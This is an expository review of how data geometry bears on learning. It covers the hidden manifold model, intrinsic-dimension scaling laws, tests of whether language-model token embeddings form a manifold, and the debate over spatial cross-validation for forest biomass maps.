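Each row of $F$, which Goldt and colleagues call a feature vector, is the pattern that one hidden coordinate adds to the input. Dividing by $\sqrt{D}$ keeps the values on the same scale for any $D$. A teacher with $M$ hidden units then computes the label from $c$ instead of $x$:

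$$y=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\tilde v_m\,g\!\left(\frac{\tilde w_m\cdot c}{\sqrt{D}}\right).$$

Here $\tilde w_m$ and $\tilde v_m$ are the incoming and outgoing weights of hidden unit $m$, and $g$ is an S-shaped function. The student receives $x$ and $y$ but never $c$.

In an example with $D=2$ and $N=3$, the rows of $F$ are $(1,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1)$, and $f$ is the hyperbolic tangent. The hidden coordinates $c=(1,-2)$ mix to $(0.71,-1.41,-0.71)$, and applying $f$ to each value gives $x=(0.61,-0.89,-0.61)$. The third mixed value is always the sum of the other two, so the first two features determine the third, and all inputs lie on a curved two-dimensional surface in three-dimensional space.

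Each sample gets a new draw of $c$, while $F$, $f$ and the teacher stay the same, so the samples are iid, like points at independent random angles on a circle.

In most of their experiments, Goldt and colleagues used the sign function as $f$, which turns positive values into 1 and negative values into −1. The inputs then sit at corners of a cube instead of on a smooth surface. Setting negative values to zero and leaving the others unchanged gave similar results, so this detail seems not to matter.

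The first version of their paper (2019) compared several combinations of inputs and labels, using a surface with $D=10$. For the artificial datasets, the entries below apply to students with at least as many hidden units as the teacher.

| Inputs | Source of the labels | Do two trained networks agree on static? | Plateau? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Random teacher that reads $x$ | Yes | Yes |
| Static | Teacher trained on MNIST that reads $x$ | Yes | Yes |
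| Hidden surface | Random teacher that reads $x$ | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden surface | Random teacher that reads $c$ | No | No |
| MNIST | Odd or even digit | No | No |

Only the full model reproduced the MNIST results; putting the inputs on a surface was not enough, and neither was taking labels from a network trained on digits. Students trained on the surface can still recover a teacher that takes $x$ as input because the surface is bent. It extends in all $N$ directions, so the data constrain all the student's weights. When Goldt and colleagues left out the bending function $f$, the inputs filled only a flat $D$-dimensional slice of the space. The weights in other directions could then take any value, and two students agreed on random noise no more often than chance.

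### Why the model can be solved

A hidden unit in the student first computes a weighted sum of the $N$ features. If the features were independent, the central limit theorem would make this sum approximately normal. On the hidden surface they are dependent, but when $D$ is large, any two of them are only weakly correlated. By the Gaussian Equivalence Property, as Goldt and colleagues call it, the sums in the student and the teacher still have a joint normal distribution. This holds in the limit where $D$ and $N$ grow in a fixed ratio, provided the networks have few hidden units and the student's weights have no special alignment with $F$.

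A joint normal distribution depends only on its means and covariances. One can therefore predict the course of training from how closely the student's hidden units resemble each other and the teacher's, without knowing where each sample lies. Goldt and colleagues derived equations for these quantities, assuming that the student sees each sample once. When $D$ is much smaller than $N$ and the two networks are the same size, seven numbers that change during training describe the whole process.

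The equations also show that bending the inputs with the sign function makes each feature act like 0.80 times the mixed value plus independent noise with a variance of 0.36. The student has $N$ noisy readings of $D$ hidden coordinates, and the noise averages out better when there are more readings per coordinate. The noise left in each recovered coordinate is roughly $0.57\,D/N$ of that coordinate's variance, which is 1% when 784 pixels encode 14 coordinates and about 10% when they encode 140.

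So for a fixed number of pixels, the final error grows with the surface's dimension $D$. Real images are at the low-error end of this range because their intrinsic dimension is small compared with their number of input values. Goldt and colleagues cite earlier estimates of about 14 dimensions for MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels, and about 35 for CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs with 3,072 values each. Both ratios are under 2%. At a much higher ratio, with $D=250$ and $N=500$, students with more hidden units did worse because they overfitted.

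Normally distributed hidden coordinates are a strong assumption, since real data often form clusters, such as the ten digits. In *Gaussian Universality in Neural Network Dynamics with Generalized Structured Input Distributions*, Bae and Jeong (2024) drew the coordinates from mixtures of 2 to 16 normal distributions. Training then departed from the theory's predictions, and departed further as the distributions moved apart. But when they rescaled each coordinate to have mean 0 and variance 1, the predictions held again. The theory's accuracy thus seems to depend more on the coordinates' means and variances than on the shape of their distribution.

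### Simple functions first

In the final version of the paper, from 2020, Goldt and colleagues trained student networks of several sizes on labels from a teacher network with ten hidden units. At first, every student's error fell to about the level of a student with a single hidden unit. The larger students improved further only with more training, and the largest did best. In effect, each large network first learned a function that a small network could have represented.

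They found the same order of learning on MNIST, CIFAR10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Comparing networks of different sizes also revealed a plateau on real images, which changes the 2019 version's conclusion that the absence of plateaus is a mark of real data. The model still matches MNIST well, but one of the two original pieces of evidence for that match depended partly on how the researchers looked for plateaus.

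Learning simple functions first might explain why networks with more weights than training samples don't always overfit. If training stops early, the network may not have learned the complicated functions that fit noise. Goldt and colleagues suggest this explanation but have not proved it.

Goldt and colleagues trained 100 networks on CIFAR10 for a single pass through the data, each from different starting weights, and recorded how often the networks classified each training image correctly. Nearly all of them got certain images right, and nearly all got certain others wrong. Shuffling the labels removed this pattern. Artificial datasets whose inputs lie on a hidden surface also contained consistently easy and hard samples, but datasets of static did not. The artificial samples are iid by construction, so samples can differ in difficulty without depending on each other, though a sample's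 difficulty is not the same as its influence.

### How many samples it takes to cover a surface

The hidden manifold model relates the final error to the surface's dimension, and a geometric argument relates that dimension to the number of samples. Covering a line of length 1 with points at spacing $e$ takes about $1/e$ points, a square takes about $(1/e)^2$, and a $d$-dimensional surface takes about $(1/e)^d$. Halving the spacing therefore takes 4 times as many points when $d=2$, but $2^{14}$, or about 16,000, times as many when $d=14$. If MNIST digits filled all 784 dimensions, halving the spacing would take about $10^{236}$ times as many.

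When $n$ samples cover a $d$-dimensional surface, the spacing between them is proportional to $n^{-1/d}$. How fast the prediction error falls also depends on how the model fills the gaps. If it copies the label of the nearest sample and the target function is smooth, the error is proportional to the spacing, so the squared error falls as $n^{-2/d}$. If it instead fits a linear function around each sample, only the target function's curvature causes errors. These are proportional to the square of the spacing, so the squared error falls as $n^{-4/d}$.

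| Intrinsic dimension | Samples needed to halve the spacing | To halve the squared error by copying | To halve the squared error with straight lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 14 | 16,384 times | 128 times | 11 times |
| 18 | 262,144 times | 512 times | 23 times |
| 35 | 34 billion times | 185,000 times | 430 times |

Some image generators come close to copying their training data. *Representation Gap* (Perera, Alves dos Santos and colleagues, 2026) analyses diffusion models, which generate samples by gradually removing noise. A diffusion model that minimises its training objective exactly can only reproduce its training samples. The paper proves that the average squared distance from a point on the true surface to the nearest output such a model can produce falls as $n^{-2/d}$, where $n$ is the number of training samples and $d$ is the dimension of the surface.

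The effective $d$ depends on the model as well as the data, because building a symmetry into the model lowers it. A sphere has two dimensions, but a model that automatically rotates each sample around an axis needs to learn only the position along that axis. In experiments by Perera and colleagues, building in this symmetry changed the rate from $n^{-1}$ to $n^{-2}$, as the theory predicts for a drop from two dimensions to one.

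The error falls with the same exponent whether samples are iid or placed to cover the surface as well as possible. Iid sampling only reduces the effective number of samples by a constant factor. For pictures of a cup on a turntable, 1,000 random angles cover the circle about as well as 408 evenly spaced ones, so replacing iid sampling with perfect coverage would help a little more than doubling the dataset.

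### Measuring the dimension

These predictions are useful only if researchers can measure $d$, and small differences matter. Perera and colleagues estimate 13 for MNIST, close to the older figure of 14. But for CIFAR10 they estimate 18, which is about half the figure of 35, though within the range of 13 to 26 from earlier work they cite. By the covering argument, halving the spacing would take about 262,000 times as many images if $d$ is 18 and 34 billion times as many if it is 35.

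One widely used method compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours. Let $\mu$ be the distance to the second neighbour divided by the distance to the first. If the surface is nearly flat and the samples evenly spread at that scale, $\mu$ exceeds a value $m$ with probability $m^{-d}$. The second neighbour is then more than twice as far away as the first in a quarter of cases when $d=2$, but in only one case in 16,384 when $d=14$. The estimate from $n$ samples is

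$$\hat d=\frac{n}{\sum_i\log\mu_i}.$$

Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, explains why the estimated dimension of the surface depends on scale. Noise pushes samples off the surface in every direction, so the estimate is too high in neighbourhoods about as small as the noise. Larger neighbourhoods avoid this problem but may include curvature. Doimo recommends estimating the dimension over a range of neighbourhood sizes and looking for a stretch where the estimate is stable. A single figure such as 14 or 35 should therefore be reported with its scale, and it rests on the assumption that the data form a manifold.

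### Does dimension predict performance?

Particle physics offers a fair test because the dimension is known in advance. Physicists train networks to approximate scattering amplitudes, which determine how likely each outcome of a collision is. A collision that produces $k$ particles has $3k-4$ degrees of freedom. In *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates*, Bahl, Bresó-Pla and colleagues (2026) trained networks on eleven collision processes and compared the results with the straight-line argument, which implies that the error should fall at least as fast as $n^{-4/d}$.

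As expected, the error fell more slowly for processes with more particles, and the types of particle made little difference. Processes with only two outgoing particles were exceptions, and their error fell more slowly than the trend. Their amplitudes change very sharply in places, and the straight-line assumption fails there.

But $4/d$ was a poor estimate of the exponent. For a process with five degrees of freedom it gives 0.8, but the networks with the most training data and at least 10,000 weights achieved 1.8 to 1.9. For a process with eight, it gives 0.5, but the measured exponent was 0.94. Had Bahl and colleagues extrapolated from one small training run with an exponent of 0.5, they would have predicted that an error of 0.001 required 560,000 samples, when the networks needed only 17,000. Networks can evidently fit more than straight lines between samples. Dimension is therefore better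 for predicting which of two similar problems needs more data than for predicting how much data either needs.

Similar evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, networks that break down another network's internal activity into simpler components. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) reports tests of them on artificial surfaces of at least seven dimensions. Intrinsic dimension alone accounted for 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell as the autoencoders grew wider, and curvature for 9%. Curvature accounted for 51% of the variation in the error that remained at the greatest width, and intrinsic dimension for 23%. In the layers of Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google, dimension and curvature varied together, so the paper could not separate their effects.

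Other researchers measure the dimension of a network's internal representations instead of its inputs. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, compared many trained vision models on the same images. Models with lower-dimensional representations did better on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. The relationship was strongest when dimension was measured over small neighbourhoods and weakened over large ones. Larger models and models trained on more data also tended to have lower-dimensional representations. These are correlations across trained models, so low dimension may be a result of good training rather than its cause. The measurement also requires a trained model, so researchers can't use it to decide how much data to collect.

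The relationship may differ between tasks. *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) examines networks that predict continuous quantities. Among networks whose representations had not collapsed to very few dimensions, generalisation behaved differently on tasks with scarce or noisy data than on tasks with plentiful, clean data.

For language, there is a competing explanation that uses no surface. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, start from the fact that words far apart in a text are only weakly correlated. They work with tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model processes. Suppose the correlation between tokens $k$ positions apart falls as $k^{-\beta}$. With $P$ tokens of training text, random fluctuations in the measured correlations are about $P^{-1/2}$,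 so a model can detect dependence only up to a distance of about $P^{1/(2\beta)}$. If knowing $k$ previous tokens leaves an avoidable uncertainty about the next one of about $k^{-\gamma}$, the avoidable part of the error falls as

$$P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}.$$

Cagnetta and colleagues measured both exponents in two collections of text, without fitting anything to the learning curves. The formula predicted a learning-curve exponent of 0.185 for TinyStories, a set of short machine-written stories, and 0.141 for Wikipedia articles. Models trained from scratch improved at rates consistent with these predictions. For TinyStories, where $\beta=0.88$, 100 times as much text lets a model use context about 14 times as long and cuts the avoidable error by a factor of 2.3. The experiments covered useful contexts of only a few tens of tokens, far shorter than those of current commercial models. Within that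 range, the dependence between a sample's features is enough to predict the rate of improvement without estimating dimension.

An exponent alone is weak evidence of a surface because any positive exponent can be converted into some dimension, although *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (Miñoza, Legara and Monterola, 2026) describes scaling exponents as consistent with the data's intrinsic dimension. Setting $4/d$ equal to the exponents above, 0.185 and 0.141, gives dimensions of about 22 and 28, which look plausible for text. But the same conversion would give a dimension of about 4 for the physics process that has eight.

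Estimators based on distances can mislead in the same way. *Symmetry without a manifold* (2026) examines networks that learn modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock, in which 9 + 5 = 2. The solution has the symmetry of the clock face, and the paper argues that intrinsic dimension is undefined for it. On a clock with 12 evenly spaced hours, each hour's two nearest neighbours are equally far away, so every ratio $\mu$ equals 1 and the formula for $\hat d$ divides by zero. If the points move slightly, however, an estimator returns a believable number. Before such a number is relied on, the paper recommends checking that the ratios follow the distribution the method assumes and that the estimate stays the same when the scale changes.

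## Testing whether token embeddings form a manifold

Estimators of intrinsic dimension assume that the data lie on a manifold, so they can't show that a manifold exists, which requires a test that can come out negative. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, devised such a test and applied it to the vocabularies of four language models. In every model they found tokens whose surroundings don't look like a smooth surface, although only about one token in a thousand is like this.

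A language model can't calculate with text, so it first replaces each token with a fixed list of numbers, the token's embedding. Training sets these numbers along with the model's other weights. GPT2, an early model from OpenAI, has 50,257 tokens with 768 numbers each, so its embeddings are 50,257 points in a 768-dimensional space. Researchers often assume that these points lie near a low-dimensional manifold, and some explanations of how language models behave depend on this assumption.

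Most manifold-learning tools cannot test whether token embeddings form a manifold, because they return a best-fitting surface for any data. Robinson and colleagues give the example of UMAP, a popular tool for visualizing high-dimensional data. It fits a manifold even to points that don't come from one, though the result may be very sharply curved or have very many dimensions. In 2016, Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan published a test for manifold structure but, according to Robinson and colleagues, left out the values of constants needed to run it.

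### Counting neighbours

The new test uses the rate at which a point gains neighbours as the search radius grows. If points are spread evenly over a $d$-dimensional surface, the number $N(r)$ within distance $r$ of a given point is proportional to $r^d$. Doubling the radius doubles the count on a line and quadruples it on a plane. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log N(r)\approx \log K+d\,\log r,$$

where $K$ is a constant, so a plot of $\log N$ against $\log r$ is a straight line with slope $d$.

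Suppose a token has 20 neighbours within a distance of 1, 160 within 2 and 320 within 4. The first doubling of the radius multiplies the count by 8, which is a slope of 3, and the second multiplies it by 2, which is a slope of 1. The surroundings look three-dimensional at short range and one-dimensional at longer range, as they would around a point inside a long, thick cable. A manifold without edges has the same dimension everywhere, so a significant change in slope is evidence that the embeddings do not form one, provided the radius is small enough for curvature not to matter.

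Robinson and colleagues also test for a looser structure, the fiber bundle, which is a surface with a matching extra piece (the fiber) attached at every point. The cable is an example, since it is a line with a disc attached at each point. In a fiber bundle, the slope can only fall as the search radius outgrows the fibers. The counts of 20, 160 and 320 are therefore evidence against a manifold but not against a fiber bundle. Counts of 20, 40 and 320 would be evidence against both, because the slope rises from 1 to 3. A point on a thin wire sticking out of a solid ball would give counts like these.

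### Which tokens fail

Robinson and colleagues tested every token in GPT2, Llemma7B (a model for mathematics), Mistral7B and Pythia6.9B. They tested the manifold hypothesis once per token and the fiber bundle hypothesis twice, at a smaller and a larger radius. The table gives the number of rejections at the 0.001 level.

| Model | Tokens | Manifold | Fiber bundle, smaller radius | Fiber bundle, larger radius | 0.1% of the tokens |
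|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 | 7 | 50 |
| Llemma7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 | 1 | 32 |
| Mistral7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 | 2 | 32 |
| Pythia6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

The last column matters because a test at the 0.001 level wrongly rejects up to one true hypothesis in a thousand. Without a correction for the number of tokens, chance could explain most of the manifold rejections. Robinson and colleagues say their p-values account for multiple testing. If so, even one false rejection would be unlikely.

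The main result holds even if those p-values still need correcting. Multiplying each model's smallest p-value by the model's number of tokens, a strict correction, gives less than 0.01 in all four models, and one irregular token is enough to rule out a manifold of the kind tested. The fiber bundle result holds after this correction only in GPT2, where the p-value for the token "Xan" is about $3\times10^{-8}$.

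It is less clear what the irregular tokens have in common. Robinson and colleagues describe the irregular tokens in GPT2 as ones that can only begin a word, but they mark only about two-thirds of the 68 that way in their list. They describe those in Pythia6.9B as nearly all word fragments or short meaningless strings, but more than half are whole words, such as "psychotic", "Hebrew" and "chairman". They report a mixture of word beginnings and fragments in Llemma7B and Mistral7B.

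Robinson and colleagues also suggest that tokens with several meanings may cause irregularities, as Jakubowski, Gasic and Zibrowius proposed for word embeddings in 2020. The tokens that fail the fiber bundle test include "affect" and "monitor", which can be nouns or verbs, and "aunder", which can become "launder" (clothes or money). But "Malaysian" and "Thankfully" fail it too, and many ordinary English words have several meanings. Llemma7B and Mistral7B have identical vocabularies, but their lists of irregular tokens have no identifiable entry in common. If double meanings were the main cause, some overlap would be likely. Robinson and colleagues attribute the difference to training.

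### From irregular tokens to unstable answers

According to Robinson and colleagues, if only one of two prompts with the same meaning contains an irregular token, the response to that prompt will probably be less stable. They derived this from theory and left comparing responses to such prompts to future experiments. On their conference poster, they say more cautiously that irregular tokens "may" cause instability.

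Part of the argument is that a longer prompt need not remove the irregularities, even though surrounding words often make clear which meaning of a word applies. If some tokens lie on a two-dimensional piece of the space and others on a five-dimensional piece, sequences of two tokens lie on pieces with 4, 7 or 10 dimensions, and longer sequences are no more uniform.

The other part is a theorem about a model's output, based on a result in *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts* (2025). Suppose the token embeddings lie within a manifold of dimension $d$, each embedding has $\ell$ numbers and the model reads $w$ tokens at a time. If someone collects $m$ tokens of output, with

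$$\frac{2wd}{\ell}<m\le w,$$

then almost any transformer, in a technical sense, carries a faithful copy of the space of prompts into its output, including the irregular points. A suitable $m$ can exist only if $d$ is less than half of $\ell$. With dimensions estimated at the smaller radius, Mistral7B and Pythia6.9B meet the condition easily. GPT2 narrowly misses it, since its estimated dimension is 389 and half of $\ell$ is 384, and Llemma7B misses it by a long way. All four meet it with the lower estimates from the larger radius.

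However, the theorem doesn't show that small changes to a prompt cause large changes in the response. A faithful copy here means a continuous one that can also be continuously reversed. Stretching a rubber sheet with a figure eight drawn on it preserves the crossing, but doesn't suddenly separate nearby points. *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts* does show that the topology of the token space can be recovered from a model's responses alone, which supports the claim that the space's shape affects the output. To test stability, researchers could replace irregular tokens with synonyms that are about as common, sample many responses to each version and compare how much the responses vary.

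### What a rejection can mean

Any finite set of points lies on some smooth curve if the curve may bend sharply enough, so the claim that tokens lie on a manifold is testable only with a limit on bending. Robinson and colleagues set this limit through the reach, the largest distance from the surface within which every point in space has a single nearest point on the surface. A circle of radius 5 has a reach of 5, because its centre is equally close to every point on it. A sheet that folds back to within 0.2 of itself has a reach of at most 0.1. Once the search radius exceeds the gap between layers, the count includes tokens from the other layer, and the slope can rise even though the sheet is smooth everywhere.

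The reach is hard to estimate from data. Robinson and colleagues chose a value by inspecting plots for a random sample of tokens, and they acknowledge that if the true reach is smaller, a manifold could still fit the data, but only with high curvature. A rejection therefore means that the region around a token is either irregular or sharply curved. They expect instability in both cases, so the difference matters less for their purposes than for the manifold hypothesis.

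Uneven density can also change the slope. Suppose tokens lie on a straight line, with 10 per unit of length within a distance of 1 from some token and 100 per unit beyond that. The token has 10 neighbours within 0.5, 20 within 1 and 220 within 2. The slope rises from 1 to about 3.5, although the line is one-dimensional. The theorem behind the test assumes a smooth density and very small radii, but with a finite vocabulary the radius must be large enough to include a useful number of neighbours. Successive counts also depend on each other because each includes all the closer neighbours, so a calculation that ignored this would overstate the significance of a slope change.

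A token that passes the test may not lie on a manifold either. A thousand points spaced evenly around a circle give a slope close to 1, even if they represent the numbers 0 to 999 in modular arithmetic, with nothing between them. So passing the test does not show that the remaining 99.9% of tokens have regular surroundings.

The most important limitation for a critique of how researchers treat training data is that token embeddings are not training samples. *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts* compares them to a finite sample from a distribution, but a vocabulary is a fixed list. Each token has one embedding, and training adjusts the embeddings together. Irregular embeddings are therefore not evidence that the training texts were dependent or came from different distributions. They also don't show whether the texts themselves lie near a manifold, which is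 a separate question from the intrinsic dimension of image data.

### Spaces with more than one dimension

Before the formal test existed, Robinson, Dey and Sweet (2024) proposed in *The structure of the token space for large language models* that token embeddings form a stratified space, which is made of pieces (strata) that can have different dimensions. A wire attached to a ball is a simple example. In GPT2, they estimated a median dimension of about 16 for tokens containing a digit and 498 for the rest. The poster for the later paper shows several peaks in GPT2's distribution of dimensions. Numbers, months, weekdays and compass directions form the peak at the lowest dimension, and word fragments are most common in the peak at the highest.

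The exact dimensions are much less certain than the differences between groups. For Llemma7B, the median dimension in the 2025 paper is 4,096 at the smaller radius, equal to the number of coordinates, and 11 at the larger one.

Curry, Lagasse and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Stratified Space Structure of an RL Game*, applied the neighbour-counting method outside language. They trained a transformer to play a game in which a character collects two coins while avoiding moving spotlights, and examined how the network represented about 4,500 screen images. The local dimensions fell into four clusters between 6 and 21. Images with more spotlights tended to have higher dimensions, which is plausible because each extra spotlight adds a position for the network to represent.

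Curry and colleagues plotted the neighbour counts for eight of the images. In four plots the slope fell and then rose, which is inconsistent with a fiber bundle, but the team did not test whether the changes were significant. The images came from 250 runs of about 18 steps each, and successive images in a run are similar, so the effective sample size is probably well below 4,500.

They also proved that a stratified space can produce almost any pattern of slopes, as long as the slopes are whole numbers and the count eventually stops growing. Stratified spaces could therefore explain nearly every rejection, but for the same reason, neighbour counts at a single token can hardly ever be evidence against them. A more informative hypothesis would specify in advance which tokens belong to which piece and what dimension each piece has.

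*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites the token result and assumes only that, within each sufficiently small neighbourhood, a smooth manifold or a small union of them approximates the embeddings. The dimension can then differ between numbers and word fragments. But Robinson and colleagues' rejections also concern small neighbourhoods, so this weaker assumption may still fail at the irregular tokens.

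*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026), by contrast, assumes that each layer of a model has a single smooth, connected manifold, and that the token embeddings lie on the first layer's manifold. The token result does not strictly contradict this, since a sufficiently curved manifold can pass through any finite set of points. But such a manifold may help little in predicting what lies between the tokens.

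### Data with no surface to find

Some data are discrete. In modular addition, for example, there is no number between 3 and 4, so more samples can't fill in a surface. *Symmetry without a manifold* reports that when random noise was added to the exact solution, the estimated dimension kept changing with the size of the noise over a thirtyfold range. The same test on a torus (the surface of a ring) gave a stable estimate near 2. For one trained network, the estimate was 68, although the embeddings had only 64 coordinates. The networks' test error also fell exponentially as hidden units were added, instead of following the power law that the geometric argument predicts.

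Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, consider such tasks together with datasets that have too few samples to reveal a surface, and call both sparse. They argue that networks can succeed on sparse data by using a different structure, normal alignment. A classifier is normal-aligned if, near each training sample $x$, its outputs respond only to changes along the direction of $x$ itself. To first order, a small change $\delta$ in the input then changes the outputs by

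$$c\,(x\cdot\delta),$$

where $c$ is a list with one number per class. For $x=(3,4)$, a small step in the direction $(4,-3)$ has no effect, because $3\times4-4\times3=0$. Walker and colleagues prove that, for sparse data and with a limit on how strongly the outputs may respond, such a classifier achieves the lowest possible training loss.

Whether a dataset is sparse in this sense also depends on the model. When Walker and colleagues trained a network on part of MNIST, adding more altered copies of the images reduced normal alignment. On a fixed number of CIFAR10 images, larger networks were more strongly aligned than smaller ones. A set of photographs may therefore be dense enough for a small network to learn the surface between them, while a larger network treats them as isolated points.

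## Maps trained on field plots that lie close together

Two patches of forest a kilometre apart share a climate and usually a soil type, so they tend to hold similar amounts of wood. If researchers split such patches at random into training and test sets, nearly every test patch has close neighbours in the training set. A model can then score well by copying the values of those neighbours, so its score is weak evidence of how well it predicts forests that nobody has measured. Ecologists disagree about how to fix this, partly because the proposed tests measure different things.

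### Forest biomass in central Africa

In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models* (2020), Ploton, Mortier and colleagues studied maps of aboveground biomass, the mass of living trees per hectare, which are used to estimate how much carbon forests store. Two well-known maps of the tropics showed opposite regional patterns in central Africa, even though the models behind them appeared highly accurate. Ploton and colleagues suspected that random test sets had hidden the models' weakness, so they repeated the standard procedure on an unusually large set of field data.

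The data came from logging concessions in five countries, where surveyors had measured 11.8 million trees in more than 190,000 plots. Ploton and colleagues averaged the biomass of the plots within each 1 km square. They excluded squares with too few plots or recent forest loss, which left 28,225. Each square had 36 features, of which nine were satellite measures of reflected light and 27 were measures of climate, terrain and soil. They trained a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each decision tree sorts the squares into groups by yes-or-no questions about their features, and predicts a square's biomass as the average for the training squares in its group.

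They first ran an ordinary cross-validation with ten random parts. Then they grouped the squares into 44 clusters, none more than 150 km across, and held out one cluster at a time. In the table, $R^2$ is the squared correlation between predicted and measured biomass, so 1 means a perfect linear relation and 0 means none.

| Test | $R^2$ | Typical error (tonnes per hectare) |
|---|---|---|
| Random tenfold split | 0.53 | 56.5 |
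| Whole clusters held out | 0.14 | 77.5 |
| Always predicting the training average | – | 82 |

When whole clusters were held out, the model's error was only about 5% lower than that of a rule that ignores every feature. Even this test was somewhat lenient, because a square at the edge of one cluster can lie close to squares in the next. Ploton and colleagues therefore also tested single squares after deleting all training squares within a chosen radius. With no deletion, $R^2$ was 0.50. It fell to about 0.15 when the nearest training square was 50 km away, and to almost zero beyond 100 km. Biomass was spatially correlated up to about 120 km.

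### How a model scores well by recall

In a random tenfold split, each neighbour of a test square has about a 90% chance of landing in the training set. If a test square has three measured neighbours, all three are missing from the training set only about one time in a thousand. The model therefore only has to find a neighbour with a value close to the test square's, and the training set almost always contains one.

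The features make this easy because they indicate roughly where a square is. Climate and terrain change gradually across a region, and a combination of 36 values is nearly unique to one place. When Ploton and colleagues trained a model to predict a square's coordinates from its features, its typical error was about 25 km. A decision tree that groups squares with similar features therefore tends to group neighbours, and its prediction is roughly the average biomass nearby. This would work even if rainfall and reflected light had no effect on biomass.

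Suppose half the variation in biomass lies between regions and half within them, and each region has ten plots. A model that recognises only the region predicts the biomass of a held-out plot as the average of the other nine plots in that region. Its squared error is $0.5\times(1+1/9)\approx 0.56$ of the total variance, so it accounts for 44% of the variation. In a region without plots, the same model can do no better than predict the overall average, so it accounts for none of the variation.

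To check that recall explained their own result, Ploton and colleagues trained a second random forest on latitude and longitude alone. It did about as well as the full model at every distance. They found the same pattern in a published world map of nematodes (tiny worms that live in soil). The map's makers had reported an $R^2$ of 0.86 from a random split, and a model trained on coordinates alone reached 0.8. Ploton and colleagues leave open whether satellites can measure biomass, since other features, such as seasonal changes in reflected light, might work better.

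A common diagnostic also failed to reveal the problem. Analysts often check whether a model's errors form a spatial pattern, which would suggest that the model has missed something. Under the random split, the errors showed no pattern because the model had learned it from nearby training plots. Roberts, Lahoz-Monfort and colleagues (2017) had warned that cross-validation seriously underestimates error when it ignores structure in space, time, groups or evolutionary descent.

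### A reply from sampling theory

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, objected that correlation between plots doesn't invalidate a test. A map's accuracy is an average over all its cells. If researchers draw test cells at random from the whole map, with known chances of selection, the average error on those cells is an unbiased estimate of the map's error, however strongly neighbouring cells resemble each other. Some test cells will lie close to training plots, as they should, because some of the map's cells do.

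To compare the methods, Wadoux and colleagues needed to know the true biomass everywhere in a forest, so they treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon basin, 928 by 1,642 km, as the truth. They drew 500 training cells from it, trained a random forest on 28 features and compared each method's estimate of the error with the actual error over the whole map. They repeated this 500 times for each of three ways of placing the training cells.

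The random test sample was unbiased in every case. Random cross-validation was nearly unbiased when the training cells lay on a regular grid or at random locations, but too optimistic when they lay in clusters. The two spatial methods used by Ploton and colleagues were too pessimistic. The worst one deleted all training cells within 350 km of the test cell.

The distances explain much of this pessimism. With 500 cells scattered at random over 1.5 million square kilometres, a typical point on the map is about 28 km from the nearest training cell. The 350 km rule tests the model at more than ten times that distance, and each deletion removes up to a quarter of the training area.

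The simulation also shows that dependence alone did not cause the error in the African study. The Amazon cells were strongly correlated too, yet a random split worked well when the training cells covered the map evenly. A random split fails when samples are dependent and also cluster in places unrepresentative of the map. The African plots meet both conditions, since they form dense groups separated by large unsampled areas. Wadoux and colleagues' results therefore suggest that 0.53 is too high for the whole region, though 0.14 may be too low for areas close to the concessions.

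### Matching the test to the map

Much of the dispute disappears once each method is paired with the question it answers.

| Method | Question |
|---|---|
| Random cross-validation | How accurate is the model at places as close to the plots as the plots are to each other? |
| Holding out whole clusters or blocks | How accurate is it in an area with no plots of its own? |
| Deleting neighbours within a radius | How does accuracy change with distance from the nearest plot? |
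| Random sample of the whole map | How accurate is this map on average? |

The last method usually requires new fieldwork, which may be too expensive. For researchers who have only their existing plots, Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, recommend choosing a test that suits the map. They measure the distance from each map cell to the nearest plot, then divide the plots into folds so that the distances from held-out plots to the nearest training plot have a similar distribution. The result is close to a random split when the plots are evenly spread, and resembles holding out whole blocks when there are large gaps between them.

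Linnenbrink and colleagues repeated the Amazon simulation with two more arrangements, one in which the plots missed some areas and one in which the model had to predict a separate region. Their matched folds gave reliable estimates in every case except the separate region, where all forms of cross-validation were too optimistic because no division of the existing plots can imitate conditions that none of them contain. For such cases, they recommend restricting both the predictions and the accuracy figure to the "area of applicability", where the features are about as similar to the training data as those of the held-out plots were during cross-validation. Random cross-validation produces a better accuracy figure, but that figure applies to a smaller area.

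*Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction* (2026) proposes keeping the folds and reweighting the results. Suppose the average error is 50 tonnes per hectare near the plots and 80 far from them. If 80% of the test plots are near other plots but only 30% of the map is, the plain average is 56 and the weighted average is 71. Reweighting needs at least some test plots in remote places, and a few of these may determine most of the result.

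Many researchers still use blocks of a fixed size. *Comparing statistical learning models in wastewater-based epidemiology* (2026) divides 152 sewage treatment sites into ten groups of blocks, with a block size close to the distance over which norovirus concentrations are correlated. This is a demanding test of prediction in areas without a site, but by Linnenbrink and colleagues' reasoning, it could understate accuracy in the gaps between nearby sites.

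### From distance to time

Random splits leak in time series as well. Suppose a model predicts tomorrow's temperature from the previous 32 days. Consecutive examples share 31 of their 32 input values, so a random split puts nearly identical inputs in both the training and test sets. A common remedy is to train on the earlier part of the series and test on the later part, without letting any input window cross the boundary.

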